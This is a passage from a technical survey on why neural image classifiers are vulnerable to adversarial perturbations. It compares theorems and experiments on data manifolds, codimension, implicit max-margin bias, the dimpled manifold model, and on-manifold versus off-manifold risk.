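Theorem 4 turns the factor of 2 between the two conditions into a difference in sample size. Its setting is two parallel flat pieces of dimension q at distance 2 from each other, so h = 1. Here the exact requirements are δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbours and δ ≤ √(1 − ε²) for the ball-based learner. The number of points needed to cover a flat piece grows as 1/δ^q, so the ball-based learner needs more training points by a factor of

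2^q / (1 + ε)^(q/2), which is at least 2^(q/2).

For q = 12, one of the estimates for a single MNIST digit, the factor is at least 64, and for ε = 0.5 it is about 360. The factor depends on q and not on the codimension, so a single normal direction is enough to produce it, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present this as a problem of high codimension. They proved it only for flat pieces.

### How little of the tube the training balls cover

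Codimension does its real work in Theorem 5. Adversarial training typically perturbs each training point by up to ε, so it teaches the network about balls of radius ε around those points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked what fraction of the tube these balls cover. For r training points on a manifold of finite volume, and any ε up to the reach τ, they give the bound

fraction covered ≤ π^(q/2) · [Γ((d − q)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · r ε^q / vol(M),

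where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. If q, r, ε and vol(M) stay fixed while the codimension grows, the bound falls to zero at about the rate (2π/(d − q))^(q/2).

If M is a large flat piece with q = 12 and d = 784, and the training points lie on a regular grid just dense enough for the balls to cover all of M, then by their formula for this case the balls cover at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the tube.

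Does the theorem really hold for curved manifolds? The proof divides an upper bound on the volume of the balls by a lower bound on the volume of the tube. The lower bound is vol(M) times the volume of a (d − q)-dimensional ball of radius ε. On some curved manifolds the tube is smaller than that. By Weyl's tube formula, a classical result in geometry, this happens for every closed surface with two or more handles in three-dimensional space. However, the correction terms in Weyl's formula vanish if M stays the same and the codimension grows, so the theorem's limit survives. (This check is not in the paper.)

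A more important reservation, also derived here and not taken from a published result, is that slightly larger balls would fix the poor coverage. Suppose a point lies at height ε above flat M, and its nearest point on M is at distance δ from the nearest training point. By Pythagoras, its distance from that training point is √(ε² + δ²), so it lies just outside the ball of radius ε. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, and so just outside the balls. In the example with one part in five billion, δ equals ε, so balls of radius 1.41ε would cover the entire tube apart from a rim at the edges of the flat piece. On a curved manifold, a radius of ε + δ always suffices, by the triangle inequality.

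Theorem 5 is therefore good evidence that training on balls of radius ε does not guarantee robustness in a tube of the same radius, but much weaker evidence that the classifier makes mistakes in the part of the tube the balls don't cover. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say that adversarial examples follow if the classifier behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. A trained network does not behave arbitrarily there, so whether it makes mistakes depends on how training shapes its predictions in that region.

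They have another argument in which curvature itself makes robustness expensive. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces. Suppose the classes are two concentric circles in the plane with radii 1 and 3. A triangle is enough to separate them. To be robust to perturbations of size ε, the boundary has to stay between the circles of radius 1 + ε and 3 − ε, and it then needs at least

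π / arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε))

straight segments. For ε = 0.9 that means at least 8, and the number grows without limit as ε approaches 1. Two parallel lines, by contrast, need a single straight boundary however large ε is. Their Theorem 7 extends the argument to concentric spheres of dimension d − 1, where the required number of linear regions can grow exponentially with d. But these spheres have codimension 1, so whatever makes robustness hard here is not an abundance of normal directions.

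Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on concentric circles and saw robustness fall as they added input coordinates. But the circles always lay in a plane, so at least part of the effect could have the same explanation as for linear subspaces, where training doesn't change the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the data.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers an account of how a network arrives at its boundary, which none of these theorems describes. (Melamed is also the first author of the 2023 proof for subspaces.) In the paper's illustration, the data manifold is a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, and clusters of red and blue training examples alternate on it like the squares of a chessboard. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on such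 data, the boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls between clusters that most people would expect.

They divide training into a fast clinging phase and a slower dimpling phase. Before training, the boundary has a random orientation. Suppose it passes well above the sheet in some region, so that the network classifies everything there as blue. The blue clusters are already classified correctly and have little effect on the boundary, but the red clusters are misclassified, and each update moves the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue clusters move it up. In both cases, the boundary ends up close to the sheet. After that, the network only has to move the boundary a little past each cluster, which creates the dimples.

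Shamir and colleagues argue that the dimples are shallow because a gently bending boundary is easier to learn. Suppose the network's output must be +1 at a red example and −1 at a neighbouring blue one, and that it rises by G for every unit of height. The boundary then has to pass 1/G below the red example and 1/G above the blue one, so if G is large, it barely has to bend between them. A large G also makes the network easier to attack, because a vertical step of just over 1/G changes the label.

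The model explains why adversarial perturbations look like noise. They are roughly perpendicular to the direction of the other class, so they need not resemble it. The model also suggests why adversarial training may reduce accuracy, since the training makes the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends.

The dimpled picture also offers an explanation of an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a new network on adversarially perturbed images labelled with the wrong classes the perturbations had induced. The new network nevertheless classified many ordinary images correctly. In this picture, the original boundary passes a distance ε below the cats. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, and the researchers label it guacamole. The new network learns a boundary ε above these moved images, which is again ε below the original cats, so it recognises them as cats.

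This argument is attractive but intuitive, not a theorem, and one of its claims fits poorly with the subspace results. Shamir and colleagues say that networks develop large perpendicular gradients because these make training easier. Under the conditions of the subspace results, with the sheet passing through the origin, the vertical gradient is large because of the initial weights, not because it is useful. Training could partly adjust this gradient if the output weights were trained too. It could also do so if the sheet were halfway up the cube, as in their picture, because the sheet's points would then span all three dimensions and every update could have a vertical part.

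The claim about inward pressure seems to hold for curved manifolds too, since a wrongly labelled example pulls the boundary towards itself whatever the shape of M. But a boundary that clings to a curved M has to follow every bend as well as form dimples, so it loses some of the simplicity that was supposed to explain the clinging. Shamir and colleagues write that they do not fully understand the global structure of the image manifold but expect it to be "fairly benign". Their synthetic demonstrations of the two phases use a straight line and a plane. Their experiments on natural images provide evidence about whether real networks behave this way, but cannot show that they must.

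### Why the gradient points away from the manifold

Part of the picture does have a proof for curved manifolds. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, start from the observation that a well-trained network that generalises has a loss close to zero all over M. Suppose the expected loss g is exactly constant on M near a point x. Then for every nearby point x′ on M, the mean value theorem gives a point ξ on the segment between x and x′ with

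0 = g(x′) − g(x) = ∇g(ξ) · (x′ − x).

As x′ approaches x along M, the direction of x′ − x approaches a tangent direction, and ∇g(ξ) approaches ∇g(x). Every tangent direction arises in this way, so ∇g(x) is orthogonal to the whole tangent space. An attack that follows the gradient therefore first leaves M at a right angle, which is roughly what Stutz and colleagues observed in experiments.

The proof works for any smooth manifold and any loss with a continuous gradient. Curvature doesn't matter because the proof uses only the tangent space at x. (A ReLU network has no gradient at points where a neuron is switching between active and inactive, but such points are exceptional.) This looks promising for the open problem, which concerns precisely the perturbations normal to the manifold.

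What the argument leaves open is the size of the gradient. The bent rim with points (R cos θ, R sin θ, a cos 2θ) makes this easy to see, in an example that is not in the paper. The function

F(x) = x₃ − a(x₁² − x₂²)/R²

is zero at every point of the rim. Start with a loss that is constant everywhere near the rim, and add cF to it for some number c. The loss on the rim does not change at all. At the point (R, 0, a), however, the gradient is now c(−2a/R, 0, 1), which is normal to the rim and can have any length, depending on c. It can also be zero, and then the proof is still correct, because the zero vector is orthogonal to everything. The values of the loss on M simply do not determine how steeply it rises beside M.

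A real network's loss is only nearly constant on M. The small variations along M hardly affect the gradient's direction when the normal gradient is large, but they may dominate when the normal gradient is small too, and the gradient can then point anywhere. The argument is therefore most reliable for networks that already have a large normal gradient, and it cannot be used to show that a network has one.

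This also resolves an apparent conflict with the conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the image manifold. Removing the normal part of the gradient would leave nothing if the loss were exactly constant on M, but if the loss varies a little along M, removing most of the normal part leaves a small gradient that points mostly along M.

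The loss gradient is also a poor guide to vulnerability because the logistic loss flattens as the network's output N grows. At a correctly labelled point with an output of size 5, the gradient of the loss is less than 1 percent as long as the gradient of N. The loss gradient can therefore be tiny even when the decision boundary is very close. An attack depends on the size of the normal gradient of N relative to the size of N(x).

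### Postulated classifiers and trained ones

Curvature plays a larger role in the manifold attack model of *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023). An adversarial example transfers if it is computed for one network and also fools another. In their model, M can be any compact smooth manifold, and Theorems 4.8 and 4.13 tie the existence of transferable examples to its curvature. This is closer to the kind of condition on M sought in the open problem. But Chen and Liu assume the properties of their classifiers rather than deriving them from training, so the theorems apply to a trained network only if someone separately shows that it has those properties.

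The main weakness of this view is that it still lacks a theorem linking it to networks trained on a general curved M. For linear subspaces, the random initial weights that survive training provide this link.

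## The view that training, not dimension, decides

Haldar and colleagues doubt that those initial weights are the main cause. They argue that the random components stop mattering if training runs long enough, so the 2023 theorems describe networks that started with large weights and stopped training early. Their argument relies on a theorem by Lyu and Li, and by Ji and Telgarsky, about the long-run result of training.

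### The max-margin theorem

The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. This scaling never changes a label, so the labels depend only on the direction of the full weight vector θ. The network in the 2023 paper is homogeneous because training changes only the w_i, and doubling them all doubles N(x).

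Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, state the theorem as follows. Suppose gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss brings the loss so low that every training point must have the right label. Then the loss tends to zero, the length of θ grows without limit, and the direction of θ converges to that of a KKT point of the max-margin problem:

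minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_j N(x_j) ≥ 1 for every training point.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. For the first-layer weights, those conditions give

w_i = u_i Σ_j λ_j a_ij y_j x_j,

where a_ij is 1 if neuron i is active at x_j and 0 if it is not (or a value in between exactly at the threshold). The multipliers λ_j are never negative, and they are zero for every training point that is not on the margin.

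At a KKT point, every weight vector is a combination of training points. If the data lie in a subspace P, no weight vector has a component in P^⊥, so adding a perturbation from P^⊥ to an input does not change the network's output. Haldar and colleagues accept that the untrained weights may still matter in practice, because real training is finite, but they do not consider them the main cause of off-manifold attacks.

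They also write that the orthogonal weights converge to 0, but this is true only of the weights' direction. ŵ_i never changes, but the weight vector grows, so ŵ_i's share of it tends to zero.

The perturbation bounds are consistent in the same way. The 2023 upper bound on the perturbation is a multiple of |N(x₀)|, so it grows as the trained weights grow. The lower bound derived earlier for the flat case, |N(x₀)|/(β(√m + √ℓ)), grows just as fast, because its denominator depends only on the initial weights and the dimensions. The shortest label-changing perturbation in P^⊥ therefore grows without limit, at least wherever the limiting network's output is not zero. The growing upper bound alone would not prove that the network is becoming safer. The 2023 theorem describes the network at a finite time, and Haldar and colleagues describe its limit.

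### How long convergence takes

The slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the output N(x₀) grows. If each training step raises the output by about e^(−N), then N is about ln t after t steps, and ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to it.

In the earlier network for million-pixel images, the linear estimate of the shortest label-changing normal perturbation was 2|N(x₀)|. After about 6 million steps the output reaches 15.6, the level at which Theorem 5.1 stops guaranteeing a perturbation shorter than the image. But the linear estimate is still only about 31, or 3 percent of the image's length. It reaches 10 percent when the output is 50, which takes about 5 × 10²¹ steps. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that the normal gradient keeps its typical size. It suggests that the vulnerability can last far beyond any realistic training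 run, even though it vanishes in the limit. Small initial weights or L2 regularisation would remove it much sooner.

A proof of such a slow rate exists for a much smaller network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied the two-neuron network

σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂)

with two training points on a line, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. Gradient descent does converge to it. But for almost every starting point with loss below 0.5, the distance from the boundary to the nearer training point falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/ln t. To halve that shortfall, one has to square the number of steps.

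The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary's position,

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The denominator grows like ln t, while the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights. There is no off-manifold direction here, since the input space is the line itself, but the leftover constant has much the same origin as the untrained components. Late in training, neuron 1 is active only at x = 1, so each update changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount and w₁ − b₁ never changes again. In the plane of weight and bias, this is the component orthogonal to the one training point that still affects the neuron. (The comparison with untrained components is not in the paper.)

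Slow convergence has little practical effect in this toy network. For one range of starting weights, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the boundary stays at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4st)) away from 0, where s is the step size and t is the number of steps. With s = 0.1 and a billion steps, that is less than 1 percent of the best distance. Other starting weights give worse results. In about 10 percent of successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more, so reducing the shortfall to 0.01 requires w₁ − w₂ to reach about 100, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps at logarithmic speed. Still, a network that is 1 percent short of optimal robustness is hardly fragile. Slow convergence is a more serious problem in the subspace case, where the perturbation starts out as a tiny fraction of the input.

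Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it very unlikely that larger networks converge faster, but they have not proved it. The convergence rate also depends on the training algorithm. They cite results showing that, for linear classifiers, scaling each step by the current loss improves the rate to 1/t, and a method that also rescales the weights converges exponentially fast.

*Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer convolutional network trained on images made of patches, some containing one of a fixed set of object patterns and others containing noise orthogonal to all the patterns. It measures the filters by their stable rank, the sum of all squared entries of the weight matrix divided by its largest squared singular value, which indicates how many directions carry most of the weight. Starting from small random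 weights, after T steps the stable rank is within a constant times 1/log T of the number of patterns, even when the noise makes the data's own stable rank much larger. So training can concentrate the weights in the useful directions even when the data also vary in others. However, a low stable rank does not guarantee robustness, because the weights in the other directions may still be large enough for a small perturbation to change the network's classification.

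### Clusters on shifted flat pieces

Haldar and colleagues propose that low-dimensional data can do harm even after training converges, because in their setting training itself puts weight on the off-manifold directions.

Their data come in K clusters, each with a single label. A point in cluster c has the form

x̃ = Ax + ζ_c + ω.

Here x is a signal with q coordinates, A is a matrix with q orthonormal columns that places the signal in d-dimensional space, and ω is noise of length at most 1. All points in cluster c share one offset ζ_c, a random Gaussian vector with standard deviation γ per coordinate, so apart from the noise, each cluster lies on its own shifted copy of the same flat piece.

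The normal part of an offset is the same for every point in the cluster, so it identifies the cluster and therefore the label. At a KKT point, the normal component of each weight vector is a combination of these offsets and noise. On clean data, this component acts like an extra bias term, but an attacker can change the corresponding part of the input. Haldar and colleagues build their attack from the sum of the offsets' normal parts, each multiplied by its cluster's label.

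Theorem 4.2 bounds the perturbations needed after convergence. Let g = d − q be the codimension and p the smaller class's share of the clusters. With high probability, any typical point from a cluster has

- a normal perturbation that changes its label, with length of order q/(pγ√(Kg)) and largest coordinate of order q√(log(2g))/(pgγ);
- a perturbation along the flat piece that changes its label, with length of order √(q/K)/(p√(2 + γ²)).

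These are upper bounds, and they assume that the cluster means have length √q and are nearly orthogonal. Near-orthogonality limits γ² to order q/d.

With γ² = q/d, the bound on the length of the normal perturbation becomes (1/p)√(q/K)√(d/g). The codimension affects this bound only through √(d/g), the same factor as in the 2023 theorem. If half of all directions are already normal, adding any number of further coordinates lowers the bound by at most 29 percent. The perturbation's largest coordinate tends to zero, but mostly because the perturbation spreads over more coordinates. The bound along the flat piece is also slightly smaller than the bound in normal directions. So the theorem gives much stronger support to the claim that off-manifold attacks remain possible after training converges than to the claim that a large codimension makes them short in Euclidean length.

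The conditions are also very demanding. One requires √g γ, the typical length of an offset's normal part, to exceed about 25K. The near-orthogonality condition limits the square of this length to about q/(10K), up to a constant not specified in the main statement. If that constant is 1, even two clusters (K = 2) require an intrinsic dimension q above 50,000, whereas estimates for common image datasets are in the tens. (This arithmetic is not in the paper.) The simulations use q = 100, so they test the general trend rather than the theorem under its own assumptions.

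In those simulations, attacks that could move in any direction became more off-manifold as d grew. Small initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly, which suggests that leftover initial weights were not the main cause of the vulnerability on this data. The outcome could differ on data confined to a single subspace, because training would have no offsets from which to learn normal weights.

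Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST images, which increases d without adding information. Smaller perturbations were then enough to fool the networks, down to a limit. But the border is the same in every image, so it contains no cluster-specific offsets. It adds one direction that all the data share and many along which training would leave the weights unchanged in the two-layer setting. Their networks were convolutional and trained for 10 epochs or until the loss reached 0.02, so the experiment supports the idea that extra pixels make networks more vulnerable but doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

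### Why distance-preserving maps exclude curvature

Haldar and colleagues choose their data model so that placing the signal in the larger space does not distort it. They take this to mean preserving the straight-line distance between any two points, apart from noise and the shifts between clusters. A map that preserves these distances can only rotate, reflect and shift the signal space, so a flat piece stays flat.

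Bending preserves distances along a manifold but changes straight-line distances. If a straight strip of length πR is bent into a half-circle of radius R, for example, the straight-line distance between its ends falls from πR to 2R. The requirement therefore rules out every curved manifold before training begins. Haldar and colleagues describe their data as a union of manifolds, but these manifolds are all flat and parallel.

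Melamed and colleagues describe their result as the case in which all tangent spaces agree, but equal tangent spaces are not enough to keep the normal directions untrained. Parallel flat pieces have equal tangent spaces, yet training changes the weights in the normal directions that contain the offsets. Without noise, the offsets span at most K extra directions, and the 2023 theorems still apply to the remaining d − q − K directions.

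### When classes overlap on the manifold

Reducing images to their main components before training removes surplus dimensions, but it has not made networks robust in practice. This suggests that surplus dimensions are not the whole problem. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) propose, as a possible explanation, that the off-manifold directions are useful but slow to learn.

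This view redefines on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot and off-manifold directions as those in which they vary little. For example, wing length varies widely and separates most birds from insects, but a hummingbird may have shorter wings than a large insect. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it separates all birds from insects. A classifier that relies mostly on wing length can label nearly every example correctly even though its boundary passes close to many of them.

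Gradient descent favours such a classifier because it uses the same step size in every direction. The loss curves more sharply in directions where the data vary more, so a step size small enough to avoid overshooting there is too small for the other directions. According to the paper's rates, learning the off-manifold weights takes longer by a factor of (σ_on/σ_off)², where σ_on and σ_off are the standard deviations of the data along and off the manifold. If σ_on is ten times σ_off, the factor is 100.

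This delay can be hard to see in the loss, which falls quickly to roughly the lowest level that the on-manifold weights can reach alone and then decreases slowly. That level depends on how much the classes overlap on the manifold. If they do not overlap, the on-manifold weights are sufficient and the delay does no harm.

The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, with data spread uniformly over flat boxes. The paper does not mention that a large gap between the classes in an off-manifold direction itself makes the loss steeper there. The slow rate is therefore most convincing when that gap is about as small as the spread within each class.

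Tanay and Griffin's explanation is nearly the opposite. Their linear classifier became fragile by relying too much on low-variance directions, while the classifier here is fragile because it relies on them too little. Both explanations can be right, because the effect depends on the low-variance feature. One that really separates the classes, like the beak, can move the boundary away from the data, while one that fits only a few awkward training images tilts the boundary towards the data.

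Convolutional networks trained on MNIST had a loss close to zero on unperturbed images after about 10 epochs, but their accuracy under attack kept rising for much of a 1,000-epoch run. It rose faster with an optimiser that adapts its steps to an estimate of the loss's curvature, and reached about 80 percent when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60 percent accuracy under attack at the standard budget of 8/255 per pixel. The paper cites 0 percent for ordinary training in earlier work and 47 percent for a network trained on adversarial examples.

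These figures need checking with other attacks, because the experiments used only projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss. Very long training flattens the loss, so PGD may fail for lack of a gradient even if the decision boundary is close. An attack that targets the network's outputs instead of the loss would help to separate real robustness from this effect. The gains did not appear in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer during training.

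### Fragile networks at the max-margin point

Training can also converge to a network that is vulnerable to small perturbations within the span of the training points. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, considered r nearly orthogonal training points on a sphere of radius √d. They proved that at every KKT point of the max-margin problem, a single vector, a multiple of Σ y_j x_j, changes the network's prediction for every training point when subtracted from the positive points or added to the negative ones. If both classes are well represented, the vector's length is of order √(d/r). When r is of order d, this length is constant, while the inputs have length √d.

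Robust networks exist for the same data. Vardi and colleagues construct one with a neuron for each training point, using biases to keep each neuron inactive at every other training point. Changing the predicted label then takes a perturbation of order √d. So the fragility comes from the solution that training selects, not from the data or the architecture.

The perturbation is a combination of training points, so it is never off-manifold when the data lie on a linear subspace. The theorem does not transfer easily to densely sampled manifolds either, because neighbouring points have inner products close to d, and the condition on r would then allow fewer than one training point. A second version of the theorem limits only the number of points on the margin, but nobody knows that number in advance.

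Frei and colleagues removed the limit on dataset size by requiring only that the cluster means be nearly orthogonal, and their result also covers test points. Their clusters are Gaussian and spread in all d directions, so there is no dimension gap, yet the networks still become fragile. This is the clearest support for the view. In the follow-up, Haldar and colleagues reply that such perturbations are comparable in size to the signal and visible to people, so they do not explain imperceptible attacks. The length of the perturbations relative to the input falls roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, so they are less visible when there are more clusters.

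Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace this factor to averaging. Suppose the K cluster centres μ_c are orthogonal unit vectors, and consider

F(x) = σ(Σ μ_c · x over positive clusters) − σ(Σ μ_c · x over negative clusters).

This network has one neuron for the average direction of each class. Its output is 1 at a positive cluster's centre. Subtracting t times every positive centre and adding t times every negative one lowers the output by t for each of the K clusters, so the output reaches zero at t = 1/K. The perturbation then has length t√K = 1/√K, which is a tenth of the input's length when there are 100 clusters.

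The alternative is to give each cluster its own neuron and raise that neuron's output to a power of at least 2. With squares, many small changes add up less efficiently. The attacker has to make the sum of squares over the negative clusters exceed the square left at the original one. The smallest perturbation that does this reduces the original coordinate by one half and adds a vector of length one half in the negative directions. Its total length is about 0.71, however many clusters there are.

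Min and Vidal proved both robustness results for classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjectured that gradient flow from small initial weights finds the averaging classifier with ordinary ReLU, and the robust one with a polynomial ReLU whose power is at least 3 but not too large. Smorodinsky and colleagues report that Min and Vidal proved, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), that gradient flow does reach robust solutions with polynomial ReLU on clustered data. The proof does not bound the number of steps gradient descent needs. But if changing the activation function can make training produce a robust classifier instead of a fragile one on the same data, low dimension alone cannot determine robustness.

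### Averaging over many networks

One result in this line of work allows M to be curved. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that have a probability distribution over weights instead of one set of weights. This distribution, the posterior, combines a prior with how well each set of weights fits the data, and the network's prediction is an average over it. Theorem 1 states that the loss gradient, averaged over the posterior, is zero at almost every point of M.

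The proof assumes that M is smooth almost everywhere, that the amount of data is infinite, and that the network is large enough to represent any function needed. It also assumes that training has fully converged, so that all networks in the posterior agree on M, and that the prior gives these networks equal weight. Each network's loss gradient is then normal to M, by essentially the argument of Stutz and colleagues. Carbone and colleagues show that for every network with a given normal gradient at a point, another network agrees with it on M and has the opposite normal gradient at that point. They construct this second network by adding a function that is zero on M, much like the multiples of F on the bent rim. If the opposite networks have equal weight in the posterior, their gradients cancel.

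For the gradients to cancel, the opposite networks must occupy as much of the weight space as the originals, but the lemma states only that they exist. The paper also does not discuss a difficulty with using the loss gradient. A loss cannot be negative, so if it is exactly zero on M, every point of M is a minimum. If the loss is also smooth, its gradient at those points is zero for each network separately. The same construction applies to the gradient of the output N, where cancellation is more informative. In either case, the theorem describes points on M, so we can conclude little from it about an attack that starts with a random step off M or does not use gradients.

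In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the gradients of individual networks were far from zero, but the average gradient shrank as they included more networks from the posterior. They expect no such benefit from training networks on resampled versions of the dataset, because resampling makes the networks differ along M rather than in the directions normal to it.

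Networks trained from different random initial weights do differ in the normal directions, at least on a linear subspace. Their normal gradients tend to cancel when the networks are averaged, by a short argument that does not appear in the literature discussed here. Reversing the sign of every untrained component ŵ_i gives starting weights that are exactly as probable as the original ones. Training within P proceeds identically, but the normal gradient at every point of P changes sign, so it averages to zero over random initialisations. The average of n independently initialised networks therefore has a normal gradient about 1/√n times as long as that of one network, so 100 networks would reduce a typical length of 0.5 to about 0.05.

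A curved manifold that spans the whole input space does not have this symmetry. A reflection that leaves every data point in place also leaves every point of their span in place. The bent rim spans the whole space, so no such reflection exists for it.

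## The view that the on-manifold and off-manifold split misses part of the risk

The open problem is to determine when a short perturbation normal to M at x₀ changes the label. A network that met conditions ruling out such perturbations might still be fragile, because an attacker can step along M and off it at the same time. Zhang and colleagues worked out how much risk these mixed steps can add on any compact smooth manifold.

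They consider a classifier that assigns the sign of a score f(x), and a random data point x with label y. For a budget ε they define four risks:

- the standard risk R_std is the probability that x itself gets the wrong label;
- the adversarial risk R_adv(ε) is the probability that some point within ε of x, in any direction, gets the wrong label;
- the in-manifold risk R_in(ε) allows only points of M within ε of x;
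- the normal risk R_nor(ε) allows only points x + z with z ≠ 0 in the normal space at x and no longer than ε.

An attacker who can move in any direction can do everything the restricted attackers can, so R_adv(ε) is at least as large as each of the other three. The upper bound needs an extra term:

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + NNR(ε).

NNR, or nearby-normal-risk, is the probability that x passes both restricted tests (with budget ε in the normal directions and 2ε along M) but some other point of M within 2ε of x fails the normal test. The bound holds for every ε below a limit that depends only on M, such as the reach.

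The proof shows where the extra term comes from. Let x′ be a wrongly labelled point within ε of x, and let x″ be the point of M nearest to x′. Since x is on M, x″ is at most ε from x′ and therefore at most 2ε from x. If x″ has the wrong label too, x fails the in-manifold test. Otherwise the label changes between x″ and x′, and the step from x″ to x′ is normal to M at x″. A perturbation that mixes tangent and normal directions at x is therefore a purely normal perturbation of a neighbouring point, and a test limited to normal steps from x will miss it.

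### A classifier with narrow spikes

Zhang and colleagues use a construction in the plane to examine how large the extra term can be. M is the segment from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis, and all its points have the same label. The decision boundary runs at height 1 above most of the segment, but the wrongly labelled region reaches down to height ε/2 in n evenly spaced spikes, each of width 1/n². The arrangement below the segment is the mirror image.

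The classifier labels all of M correctly, so the in-manifold risk is zero. An attack in the normal direction with budget ε succeeds only from points directly under a spike, and the spikes have a total width of 1/n. But the gaps between spikes also shrink as n grows, so for large enough n, an attacker can reach a spike from any point on M by moving slightly sideways and then up.

With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the spikes cover 1 percent of the segment, and every point is within 0.0098 of the nearest spike. A sideways step of that length followed by a vertical step of just over 0.05 gives a perturbation about 0.051 long. Every point is therefore vulnerable at about half the budget, although 99 percent of them would need a perturbation of length 1 in the normal direction alone.

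The paper's abstract describes a case in which both component risks are zero, but in the construction the normal risk only tends to zero. According to the second part of the theorem, the difference matters: if the normal risk is exactly zero, the adversarial risk is at most R_std + R_in(2ε). The reason is that a spike always covers a small open piece of M, and data falling there would make the normal risk positive. This step tacitly assumes that the data reach every part of M. If some stretch of M carried no data, spikes above it could threaten the neighbouring data while both component risks were exactly zero. (This caveat is not in the paper.)

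A finite test set has much the same problem. With 100,000 spikes, a normal attack on 10,000 random test points would find no adversarial examples about 90 percent of the time, while a mixed attack would succeed on all of them. This makes the practical advice in the journal version, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), hard to accept as it stands. The paper suggests that reducing the normal risk alone may improve robustness without reducing accuracy. Its bound supports this when the normal risk reaches zero, but at a normal risk of 1 percent, the adversarial risk can still be 100 percent.

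The segment is straight, so curvature has nothing to do with this failure. It comes from a boundary that bends very sharply, and nobody has shown that training produces such spikes. If a network is linear around x, the split misses little. Let δ_N and δ_T be the lengths of the shortest label-changing steps in the normal and tangent directions. The shortest step δ in any direction then satisfies

1/δ² = 1/δ_N² + 1/δ_T²,

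so it is at most 29 percent shorter than the better of the two. (This is elementary geometry, not a published result.) The doubt about normal perturbations is therefore serious only for networks whose boundary changes shape over distances shorter than the attack.

### Errors on the manifold itself

An attacker may not need to leave M at all. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset from two concentric spheres in n dimensions, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. The data manifold is curved everywhere, and its only normal direction is the radial one. (A network without biases could not separate the two spheres, because it gives x and 1.3x the same label.)

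"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A PGD attack then perturbed points and returned them to their sphere after every step, so each one still belonged to its original class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

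Their Theorem 5.1 explains why errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof starts from an isoperimetric inequality: among all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the piece of the sphere that a plane cuts off. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap containing 1 percent of the sphere therefore begins only about 2.33/√n from the equator, and nearly all points lie close to the equator.

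For n = 500 and an error rate of 1 percent, the nearest error is about 0.10 away. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. The theorem involves no normal direction and no assumption about the network or its training.

This argument does depend on the model making some errors, however. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared activations, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires, so adversarial examples existed. When they started the network at a perfect solution, training produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps, because it lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

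The result carries over poorly to data of low intrinsic dimension. At an error rate of 1 percent and n = 20, the same formula gives a distance of about 0.52, half the radius of the sphere. Estimates of intrinsic dimension for single image classes are in that range, so the theorem would not imply that their errors are unusually close. The MNIST calculation by Gilmer and colleagues supports this. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1 percent of the images and lay 6.59 from an image on average, whereas the errors of a real convolutional network with a similar error rate were only 1.3 away. Something other than the error rate and the shape of the data must explain the difference.

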